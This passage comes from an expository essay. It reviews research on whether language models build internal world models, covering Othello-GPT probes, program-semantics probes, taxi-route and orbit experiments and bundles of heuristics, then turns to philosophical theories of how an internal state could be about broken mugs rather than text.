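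### An Othello board that no transcript contains

The evidence of use is stronger for a board game. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and a player who encloses a line of opposing discs flips them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network called Othello-GPT on the moves of 20 million random legal games. Each move was a single token naming a square, and the training data contained no boards or rules.

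Othello-GPT's top choice of next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games don't explain this, because a version trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%. A probe with a hidden layer could read whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time on an untrained network.

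The researchers then changed the internal states until the probe's output for one square changed to a different disc. They had to do this at several layers in turn, because later layers also use earlier states that the edit leaves untouched. They compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

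In half of the 2,000 tests, no legal game could reach the altered board. The edit worked in these tests too, cutting the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the training data could have led to such a board, so stored sequences of moves are a poor explanation for this result.

Linear probes misread at least 20% of the squares, which suggested that the network kept the board in some complicated code. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler one. The network marks each square as holding the current player's disc, the opponent's disc or nothing. Because the players alternate, a disc is black if it belongs to the current player on an odd move or to the opponent on an even move, and no weighted sum of those two facts can express this either-or rule. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" or "empty" reached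 99.6% accuracy. Adding a single vector at each layer was now enough to flip a disc, with an average of 0.10 errors.

A probe can therefore fail because the researcher tested for the wrong fact. The network might represent a mug as "no longer usable" rather than "broken", which would also cover an unbroken mug at the bottom of a lake.

Nanda and colleagues also found that late in the game the network often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. It may therefore have other ways to find legal moves that don't use the complete board, which bears on whether it has one model or several rules of thumb. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They found that all seven learned the layout of the board in very similar ways.

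### Giving the commands new meanings

The beaker experiment left open whether a network works out a situation or only keeps a record of the words that describe it. Jin and Rinard (2023) tested this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a network on 500,000 short programs for a robot that moves around a grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. Each program followed five examples of the grid before and after the program ran, but the text never described the grid in between. By the end of training, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of examples.

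Bender and Koller allowed that a learner might get meaning from examples like these, but only if its developer had equipped it to interpret them. This network was trained only to predict the next token.

Jin and Rinard trained probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each command the network produced. But the network might have stored only the commands, and the probes might have learned to carry them out. To test this, the researchers changed what the commands meant. They swapped the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right" in one version and gave all five commands new meanings in another. They then worked out where the robot would be under the new meanings and trained new probes to read this from the original internal states. Random labels would have been a poor control because they have no connection with what the commands do.

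If the states contain only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new meanings about as easily as the old ones, but the new meanings should be harder to learn if the states contain the robot's real situation.

| Type of probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
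| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings, so the states contain more than a list of commands. The evidence is these drops, not the headline figure of 82.3%, because the strongest probe reached 76.1% even for a robot that the network had never modelled. Its score also fell the least when all the commands changed, as one would expect of a probe that works out much of the answer itself.

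A version for mugs would have to do more than exchange the meanings of "broken" and "intact", because the probe could then do just as well by reversing the signs of its weights. Jin and Rinard also didn't edit the network's states, so their evidence is more about what information the states contain than about whether the network uses it. They did find that the robot's situation became easier to read from the states as the network got better at writing correct programs.

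### Directions for events that can't happen

These experiments used small worlds with exact rules, whereas *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary sentences in models trained on ordinary text. It used the four kinds of event from Hu and colleagues, for example, chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or yesterday. It tested 11 models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, with up to 13 billion parameters.

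Their method gives the probe little capacity to learn the distinction itself. For each pair of sentences, such as one improbable and one impossible, they took the model's internal state at the final full stop of each sentence and subtracted one from the other. They averaged these differences over many pairs to get a single direction. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's state lay further along that direction.

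In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions also worked on other researchers' sentences, including ones about biological impossibilities. They matched or beat the probabilities the same models gave to the sentences. Results for smaller models were mixed. According to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?*, accuracy was about 85% even for the hardest distinction, between improbable and impossible events, where guessing would get 50%.

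The directions were most useful where word associations mislead. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is nonsense made of related words, while a traveller funding research is unusual but possible. The models systematically assigned higher probability to the nonsensical sentence in such pairs, but the internal directions usually identified the possible one.

Lepori and colleagues also used the directions to predict how people would classify events. Everyone in one study said that a person could stay awake for five hours, 53% said so for five days and 5% for five years. Predictions from the directions in Gemma-2-9B were 94%, 67% and 25%. Predictions from the model's sentence probabilities were nearly the same for all three durations, at 59%, 63% and 60%.

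The evidence that the models use these directions is weaker, and Lepori and colleagues call it preliminary. They added the directions to the internal states of two models as the models generated text. Without an edit, Gemma-2-2B continued "Someone fed the child with a" with a spoon or a bottle of milk. When pushed towards "impossible", it continued with a song, a video game and a snake. The researchers compared the edited text only with unedited text. This omits the sixth step of the mug procedure, which matters because a strong push in a random direction might also make a model's writing odd.

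It is also unclear which feature of the events the directions track. The direction that separates improbable from impossible events correlated with how likely people found an event, but also with how easily they could picture it and how grammatical the sentence was. These directions also classify whole sentences, and a network could classify "the mug bounced off the tiles like a ball" as improbable without representing the mug's condition.

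### Following objects through a story

Current models can answer simple questions about where things are. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters can do better than people at such tasks. In one of its stories, Dora puts a book into a basket and then stops to check her phone, and the reader has to say where the book is. These tests measure only a model's answers, which it could reach in more than one way.

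*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) looks inside language models as they process texts about boxes whose contents change. The models tend to work out what a particular box contains only when it is needed, using the relevant earlier sentences, rather than updating a full picture of all the boxes after each sentence. The paper suggests that this is because training to predict text does little to reinforce computing things before they are needed.

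Findings from Othello may not carry over to stories about mugs. In Othello, the moves determine the whole board, and the board determines which moves are legal at every turn, so a network benefits from keeping track of the board. A story may mention a mug once and never return to it. Most of the words that follow don't depend on whether the mug is broken, and the text may never establish whether it is.

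*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) comes closer to the case of the mug by probing a language model's representations after every sentence of short stories. In one story, Mary carries some milk into a garden and leaves it there. Some of the paper's decoders use the fact that most things stay as they are between sentences and that objects move with whoever holds them. This should make the readings more reliable, but it also puts knowledge about objects into the decoder, so the paper compares these decoders with plain linear probes.

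If a model works out the mug's condition only when the text calls for it, a probe at the end of "she dropped it on the tiles" could find nothing, even if the model later continues the story correctly. A fairer test would also probe and edit the model's internal states a few sentences later, when she reaches for the mug to pour her coffee.

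## Telling one model from many rules of thumb

Suppose a probe can detect from a network's internal state that the mug in a story is broken, and changing that state changes the story to match. The network then keeps track of something about the mug, but it may still lack a single model of mugs. Many local rules, each suited to one kind of story, could produce the same states and the same answers in familiar cases.

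### States and rules for changing them

A world model consists of a set of states the world can be in and rules that give the next state for each state and event. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) defines the term similarly, as hidden states and the dynamics by which they evolve. If the set of states is finite and each event in a given state leads to exactly one next state, computer scientists call the model a deterministic finite automaton.

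Here is a small one for a mug. A dash means that the event can't happen in that state.

| State of the mug | She fills it with coffee | She drinks the coffee | She knocks it on the tap | She drops it on the tiles | She sweeps up the pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and empty | Sound and full | – | Cracked | Broken | – |
| Sound and full | – | Sound and empty | Cracked | Broken | – |
| Cracked | Cracked (the coffee runs out) | – | Cracked | Broken | – |
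| Broken | – | – | – | – | The story ends |

A program could do well in this world without following the table. Suppose it stores only the latest event, and allows drinking after filling, sweeping after dropping, and so on. Its only mistake is to allow someone to drink after she fills a mug that she knocked earlier, when the coffee has run out. If few stories contain that sequence, the program will score close to 100%. A probe would find states for "full" and "broken" in it, and editing those states would change which events it allows next.

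### Comparing histories

According to the theorem about exact prediction described earlier, a model that is right about every permitted next step has recovered its world. The same paper, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, shows that a model can be almost always right and still have recovered very little of its world. Its example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

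The paper's own tests build on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s. Two histories are equivalent if they permit the same continuations. By the theorem, the smallest automaton for a world has exactly one state for each group of equivalent histories. Any two of its states therefore differ in at least one permitted continuation, which may be long. In the table, a sound, empty mug and a cracked mug permit the same three next events. They first differ two steps ahead, because she can fill either mug but can then drink only from the sound one.

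This leads to two tests, and the program that remembers only the latest event fails both:

- **Compression.** Histories that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations. "She knocks it" and "she knocks it, then fills it" both leave a cracked mug without coffee. The program allows drinking after the second history but not after the first.
- **Distinction.** Histories that lead to different states should allow different continuations. "She fills it" leaves a full mug, and "she knocks it, then fills it" leaves a cracked one. The program allows drinking after both.

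To measure distinction, the paper looks at the shortest continuations that only one of the two histories permits. Recall is the share of these that the network also allows after that history alone. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are correct. A network gives almost every continuation some probability, so the paper counts a continuation as allowed if each step has a probability above 1%. In ordinary prose, a sensible continuation can easily contain a word less probable than that.

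### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The paper's main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides and turned routes between them into lists of directions such as "north" and "east". They trained three networks, none of which received a map. One learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and the third from random walks through the streets.

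For start and destination pairs absent from its training data, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then forced detours. At each turn, they had a set probability of replacing the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
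| Predicted next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinction: precision | 35% | 37% | 99% |
| Distinction: recall | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
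| Valid routes, 50% replaced | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Valid routes, 75% replaced | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The first two networks clearly lack a usable map. Replacing one turn in ten ruined more than 90% of their routes, whereas a driver with a map can recover from a wrong turn. Yet a probe could read their location from their internal states most of the time, so a probe can succeed on a network that has no coherent model.

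The third network is harder to judge. It failed half of the compression tests, but it still reached its destination 97% of the time when the researchers replaced half of its turns. Compression is a strict test because the researchers sampled 30 continuations after one of two histories, and the network failed if it rejected any of them after the other. The network's training data also included many wandering routes, so it had already been trained on detours.

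Even so, random slips did not fully explain its mistakes. The researchers drew the map that best fitted its routes, and that map contained impossible streets, such as one labelled northwest that ran east. When they added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan.

The training data made a similar difference in Othello. Earlier researchers had found a representation of the board inside a network trained on random games. That network scored 98% on compression and at least 99% on both measures of distinction. A network trained on championship games scored 0% on compression. When one move in ten was replaced, only 5% of its games remained legal, compared with 97% for the first network. Expert players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain much less information about the rules.

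Eight large language models also took a version of the tests, based on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating, but scored only 21% on compression. It often judged the same further clue differently after two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) returned to the Manhattan data to test whether training could reduce the problem. Training a network to predict several steps ahead made its internal states more alike for histories with the same future, but it can also teach the network steps that don't exist. In a small world with only two routes, A–C–E and B–D–E, predicting two steps ahead strengthened a link from A to D, because C and D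 both lead to E. The network produced legal routes more often and handled disturbances better when training also penalized it for predicting internal states that differed from those it later reached.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Another way to look for a model is to see what a network learns easily. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also covers tides and cannonballs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has made this step from Kepler to Newton.

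Their method, the inductive bias probe, is to train a network further on a few examples of a new task and then test how the network extends them to other cases. For the mug, a tester could invent the word "zorked", apply it to all cracked mugs and only those, and train the network on a few labelled stories. A network that already sorts stories by the mug's state should apply the word correctly to new stories, even if their wording is quite different. The tester repeats this with many random assignments of labels to states, so that success doesn't depend on one convenient labelling.

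Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' true positions. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our own solar system. Its force predictions at the other points were poor.

In a larger test, they used a program that searches for a compact formula to fit the network's predictions. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time, so the task was feasible.

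Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. Its poor force predictions are evidence that it does not readily use Newton's law. The five formulas are weaker evidence that the network contains five separate laws, because a search for compact formulas could give different results on different samples of any bad predictions.

A small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave mostly poor results. Each model received a planet's positions and 10 force values, and had to fill in the other 440. The prompt didn't say that the values were forces, and Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' training data. They therefore seem to have failed more because they didn't recognise that the law applied than because they hadn't learned it.

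The results for Othello were more mixed. Networks trained on games tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls this kind of failure state aliasing, in which distinct real states collapse into similar representations and predictions drift away from reality. But a network trained on games could learn to identify which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the same kind of network without that training. Learning to predict moves had helped it learn about the discs, even though it didn't reliably sort new cases by the whole board.

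### Why the network missed the force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure on orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the vectors for two neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as those for opposite ends of the solar system. After training, a linear probe could recover only a rough map of space from the vectors. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

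Liu and colleagues instead gave networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the networks could use. In the table, a value of 1 would mean that a linear probe recovers the quantity perfectly.

| Past positions available | Probe for the shape of the ellipse | Probe for the force |
|---|---|---|
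| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With 100 positions, the network could fit an ellipse and continue along it. With only two, it had to work from the planet's recent motion, and it came to represent the force. The network with the longer record predicted orbits more accurately, so training on prediction did not favor Newton's approach.

This reply weakens the case for concluding that a network without a Newtonian model has no model at all. A network that fits ellipses to new orbits has one compact description that covers all of them, as Kepler did. Liu and colleagues argue that such a network still lacks the mechanism behind the orbits, and they speculate that it would fail in situations unlike its training data. Similarly, a network might predict which falls break mugs without representing the stress that breaks them. It would have a model of falls, but that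 model would be of little use for predicting what boiling water does to a frozen mug.

### Bundles of heuristics

Some researchers have looked inside networks and found many small rules instead of one procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes language models doing arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Particular neurons respond when the answer lies in a certain range or its digits fit a certain pattern, and their combined effect produces the answer.

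Beckmann and Queloz (2025) collect several cases like this in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines an estimate of about 92 with separate mechanisms that give the last two digits as 95 and the last digit as 5. Othello-GPT has a rule that updates certain squares only when someone plays A4 and the neighbouring squares hold particular discs. It also has neurons that track how late in the game it is and favour moves that are common at that stage.

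A bundle of rules of thumb can also be a world model. Othello-GPT seems to compute the board with many local rules, yet the version trained on random games passes the compression and distinction tests almost perfectly. Together, its rules give nearly the right state after each move. These tests on histories measure whether a system's states and the changes between them are consistent with each other, not how many mechanisms produce them.

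Not all networks rely only on simple rules. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess program Leela represents good future moves internally, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. But Leela was trained to play chess, which rewards looking ahead more directly than predicting text does.

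*LLMs aren't world models* (2025) argues that tracking the pieces would help very little in predicting chess moves and commentary, so training does not particularly push a language model to learn it. Its author reports that one model lost track of the board by the ninth move after he played weak, unfamiliar moves. This is a fair warning about what training on text rewards. He also predicted that language models would never handle large code bases autonomously, because that requires a model of the program. That prediction now looks wrong, since by late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

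### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a matter of grasping connections, and they distinguish three kinds:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of the same thing. Researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet's internal states that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they amplified it strongly, the model described itself as the bridge. A similar state for mugs would respond to "mug", to its French translation and to "the thing she drinks her coffee from".
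- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects things to facts about them, and at its best keeps those facts up to date. Othello-GPT's changing board is their main example. For the mug, this would mean recording that it is now cracked.
- **Principled understanding** connects many facts through one rule, such as a rule about brittleness that covers mugs, plates and windows.

Their best example of principled understanding is the small network, mentioned earlier, that first memorised sums and later found a general method. It added numbers and kept the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 55 + 71 = 126 gives 13. The method treats each number as an angle on a circle, where 113 steps make a full turn. It adds the angles with the standard formulas for sines and cosines, then scores each possible answer c with a sum of terms of the form

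cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113).

Every term equals 1 at the right answer. With k = 1, the neighbouring answer 12 gets 0.998, which makes the two hard to separate. With k = 20, that answer gets only 0.44, but wrong answers further away can score highly. The network uses five values of k. Only the right answer scores highly on all five, so the network doesn't need a stored list of sums.

Large language models are rarely this tidy, according to Beckmann and Queloz. They describe a "motley mix" of memorised passages, shallow shortcuts and general procedures that run in parallel without much central control. A model may therefore contain a good mechanism that doesn't determine its output. In one set of experiments, researchers found a mechanism that correctly followed the logical form of an argument, but mechanisms that responded to how plausible the sentences sounded could override it. A network could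 likewise represent a mug as rubber and still continue with "broke", because so many other mugs in its training data broke.

Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people use shortcuts too, but think people can also override them and try to explain more facts with fewer principles. They regard this effort as part of what makes human understanding trustworthy. In their view, a language model's broad success can't justify the same trust, because the same answers could come from unifying principles or from many shallow rules.

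### How coherent a model has to be

If understanding mugs required a perfectly coherent model, few people would understand them. Many people expect a heavy mug to fall much faster than a light one, despite a lifetime of dropping things. The taxi study compared its networks with the true map and with an untrained network, but not with human drivers, who might also fail strict tests of compression. Patchy understanding alone therefore doesn't rule out having a model. The comparison with people is a weaker defense of the two networks trained on shortest routes, since most drivers can cope with a closed street.

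Generalising from small networks is also risky. The taxi and orbit networks each learned a single task from scratch, whereas a large language model learns from descriptions of the same things in many contexts. A mug appears in recipes, insurance claims and detective stories, which makes reusable states more useful to a large model, but experiments are needed to show whether it has built them.

Experiments on more recent models have had mixed results. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on unfamiliar sets of states whose layout they had to work out from a random walk in the prompt. The language models did better with extra guidance about the layout, which suggests that some of their difficulty was in building a model of it, not only in using that model.

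*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (November 2026) asked five language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to write world models of games as programs. Of the 135 programs, 134 passed the checks on whether they worked, but only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference version. The most common difference was extra structure. These programs are only indirect evidence about the systems' internal states, because the systems wrote them on request. They show that current systems can usually produce explicit states and rules for a game when asked.

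The paper also points out that when all five systems depart from the reference on the same game, it is probably because the game allows several reasonable descriptions. In a test on mugs, likewise, one system might treat "cracked" as a separate state, while another records damage on a scale from 0 to 1. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) avoid this problem in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* by searching for legal sequences of chess moves that lead a network to predict an illegal move, which is an error however the network represents the board.

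The answer can therefore be a matter of degree. A system might keep track of a mug through ten events but not a hundred, or handle cracks but not melting. A tester can measure how consistent its predictions are across different histories, how well they hold up under unusual events, and how readily it uses the same states for a new task. The network trained on random walks handled unusual events well but was only moderately consistent across histories, so neither "map" nor "heap of rules" fully describes it.

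## Deciding whether an internal state is about mugs or about text

Suppose researchers find an internal state in a text-only language model that passes the tests described so far. It becomes active when the mug in a text is broken, whatever the wording, and changing it changes what the model writes next. Call it the breakage state. Because the model receives only text, the breakage state correlates with broken mugs, with sentences about broken mugs, and with the words that usually follow those sentences. It could be about any of the three.

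The content we assign to the state determines when it is mistaken. Suppose the breakage state is active after the first sentence of each passage in the table below. The other columns give three candidate contents.

| Passage | "The mug is broken" | "The writer says the mug is broken" | "Words about breakage come next" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman writes truthfully that her mug broke. Then she describes the pieces. | Right | Right | Right |
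| A boy writes to his sister that the cat broke her mug, which is really in his bag. Then he describes the pieces. | Wrong | Right | Right |
| A woman writes truthfully that her mug broke. Then she writes about the weather. | Right | Right | Wrong |
| A woman writes that she dropped her mug on the tiles. It broke, but she leaves that out and writes about the weather. | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

A theory of content should explain which column records the state's real successes and failures. It can't appeal to a reader's interpretation or anything else that already has meaning, because it is supposed to explain where meaning comes from.

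### Smoke, dogs and horses

On the simplest theory, a state is about whatever reliably causes it, as smoke carries information about fire. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe two problems with this theory. The first is that every effect carries information about its cause, so almost everything would represent something. A common fix is to require that some system use the state because of the information it carries, as a person does when they smell smoke and leave the building. The second problem is that correlation doesn't allow a state to be wrong, just as smoke from a stage machine isn't mistaken about anything.

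The philosopher Jerry Fodor called a version of the second fault the disjunction problem, which Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain with dogs and horses. Dogs cause a certain brain state, and so does a horse in poor light. The state ought to be mistaken when a horse causes it. But if the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about anything that is either a dog or a horse in poor light, and it is right both times. It is also unclear whether the state is about the dog, the light from the dog, or the image on the retina, since all three cause it.

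The breakage state has both problems. The boy's lie activates it, so its content might be "a broken mug or a lie about one". The causal chain leading to it runs from the mug to a witness, then to a sentence and a string of tokens, and the theory gives no reason to pick the mug as its content over the later links.

A thought can be caused by something it isn't about without being mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who hears "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog. She has no false belief, but a causal theory still has to explain why her thought isn't partly about the question. Similarly, a prompt that asks what could happen to a dropped mug might activate the breakage state without any error.

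### Functions and dependence

Fred Dretske argued that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank, so a gauge stuck on "full" is wrong when the tank is empty. Engineers give the gauge its function, which would make its content derived, like that of the coin-checker. But a function can also come from learning. After a jay gets sick from eating a monarch butterfly, the brain state that indicates monarchs starts to make the jay avoid them. If a harmless butterfly with similar wings later triggers the same state, the jay has made a mistake, even if no one observes it.

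Training similarly adjusts a network's later layers to rely on the breakage state because the state indicates something useful, so the state can be wrong when that thing is absent. But during training, the state indicated both broken mugs and sentences about them. The training text also contained lies and jokes from the start, so there was never a period in which only broken mugs activated the state.

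Fodor's own solution is asymmetric dependence, which doesn't rely on learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, he published it in 1987 and refined it in 1990. The idea is that horses cause the dog state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing the state, horses that look like dogs would stop too, but dogs would still cause it if better light stopped horses from doing so. The state is therefore about dogs, and a horse that triggers it causes an error.

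The test works fairly well for the boy's letter. If honest reports of breakage no longer activated the state, lies in the same words wouldn't either, but a network that was better at spotting lies could ignore the letter and still respond to honest reports. The test is harder to apply to mugs and text. Broken mugs affect the network only through sentences, and the state would work as before if the sentences were the same but all crockery were fictional. Its response to mugs therefore depends on its response to sentences, which seems to make the state about text.

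A defender of Fodor can reply that dogs also affect us only through images on the retina, yet our thoughts are not about retinas. The dog is what the endlessly many images of dogs have in common. Likewise, a writer can say that a mug is "in bits" or that "only the handle was left", and these phrases have the condition of the mug in common. But they also have in common that a competent reader would take the writer to mean that a mug broke. So asymmetric dependence gives no clear reason to prefer the first column of the table to the second.

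### Functions from selection

According to teleosemantic theories, what an internal state represents depends on its function, which depends on its history. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so pumping is the heart's function. Likewise, an internal state's function is whatever it does that explains why creatures have it, and the state represents what it must be accurate about to perform that function. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea have developed the best-known versions of this view.

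Teleological theories allow a state to be wrong most of the time. A rabbit bolts at every rustle, and the cause is nearly always the wind. A theory based on correlation would make the rabbit's alarm about wind, but rabbits have the alarm because of the few occasions when the cause was a fox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that calling a belief true or a memory accurate evaluates it, which is a problem for anyone trying to explain content in terms of plain facts. A function supplies a standard for that evaluation, since a heart that stops pumping has failed at its function even if nobody cares about it.

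The history of an internal state doesn't always determine a single content for it. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and this response helped their ancestors catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the state represents small, dark, moving objects. Others would say that it represents flies, or toad food. If a toad snaps at a moving lead pellet, its state is correct on the first view and mistaken on the others.

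Neander's approach favours the first reading, because she looks at what the detecting mechanism evolved to respond to. Millikan looks at the consumer, the part of the creature that uses the state. As *Millikan’s teleosemantic machinery* explains, a producer makes a sign to help a consumer perform its task, and the sign's content is the condition that must hold for the sign to help. The toad's digestion needs food, so the state is about food. Shea's approach is broader. He accepts learning as well as evolution as a source of functions, and he looks for the correlations or structural matches that explain how a system succeeds at its tasks.

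In the network, the producer is the layers that compute the breakage state, and the consumer is the later layers that turn it into words. If the consumer's only job is to predict text, its success depends on words about breakage coming next, but if its job is to give true answers about mugs, its success depends on the mug being broken. So a teleosemantic theory can't determine what the state represents until we know what training rewarded.

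Millikan also thinks that the most primitive representations both describe the world and direct behaviour, and she calls them "pushmi-pullyu" representations. The breakage state could be one of these, representing the mug as broken and causing the later layers to produce text about sweeping up.

### Information that comes through writers

Coelho Mollo and Millière use these theories to argue that language models can have states about the world. Their argument has six steps:

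1. A state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and a process of selection has given the state the function of carrying it.
2. Text carries information about the world, because the people who wrote it perceive the world and act in it.
3. A network that learns from text can therefore have states that carry information about the world, by way of those people.
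4. Training is a form of selection, because it preserves internal states that help the network succeed.
5. In some training, success depends on how the world is.
6. So some of the network's states have the function of carrying information about the world. They are about it, and the words they help produce get meaning from them.

The second and third steps rely on the fact that people can also think about things they know only through others, such as quarks. Even the form of a sentence can carry information, since writers tend to mention events in the order they happened, as in "she dropped the mug and it broke". In their 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model depends entirely on others' contact with the world, which no animal does. They consider this a substantial difference but don't think it prevents the model's states from being about the world.

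The fourth step probably doesn't require training to be random, as mutation is. Training moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the penalty, which Goldstein and Levinstein call the crucial difference from natural selection. But human learning isn't a random search either, and in both human learning and training, a state persists because of what it helps the system do.

The fifth step is the hardest to defend. During pre-training, the network's immediate function is to predict the next token, and the text alone determines whether it succeeds. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish this proximate function from ultimate functions, such as describing the world accurately, which a network serves by predicting tokens. They argue that post-training creates ultimate functions, and argue separately and more tentatively that pre-training sometimes does too.

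### When training rewards accuracy

Their example for post-training is direct preference optimisation, a method in which judges compare pairs of answers. Suppose the question is what happens to a china mug dropped on tiles. Answer A is that it will probably break, and answer B is that it will bounce. The judges look only at which answer is more accurate, and they prefer A. Training then reduces this penalty:

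−ln σ(β[ln(p(A)/p₀(A)) − ln(p(B)/p₀(B))])

Here p is the probability the network now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). The constant β controls how closely the network stays to its earlier behaviour. At the start p equals p₀, so the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69. If β is 1 and the network doubles A's probability and halves B's, the penalty falls to −ln 0.8, or about 0.22.

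Training preserves the internal states that help bring about this change. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, it preserves them because they carry information about what happens to mugs, so carrying that information becomes their function. The network can still make mistakes, because a state can fail to perform its function.

The mug affects the formula only through the judges' preference for A, so one could object that the state tracks what the judges believe. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* makes this objection, arguing that pre-trained states represent statistics about which words occur together and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. If the judges wrongly think that a heavy mug falls much faster than a light one, training will reward the network for agreeing with them.

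A child learns "mug" partly from parents who approve when they believe she has it right, but her word is about mugs, not about her parents' beliefs. So this objection doesn't hold in every case where someone learns through a teacher's approval. The child also handles mugs, though, and that can reveal her mistakes and her parents'. The argument from post-training is therefore more convincing where judges check the answers, for example by looking up test results for stoneware, than where they choose whatever sounds right.

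Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict their conclusion to subjects on which post-training emphasised accuracy, so it may not cover the breakage state. That state probably formed earlier, while the network was learning to predict text. If no question in post-training depended on whether something broke, the state may have remained only because post-training didn't change it. To apply the argument, someone would have to show that rewards for accuracy helped to shape or preserve the state.

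Another objection, from the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, is that networks are already impressive before post-training, so it would be odd if such a marginal procedure gave them content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness and content are separate, since simple animals have states with content and a system could produce impressive output without any. This seems right, but it means a network could use the same internal state to give the same answer about the mug before and after post-training, and only the second answer would be about mugs.

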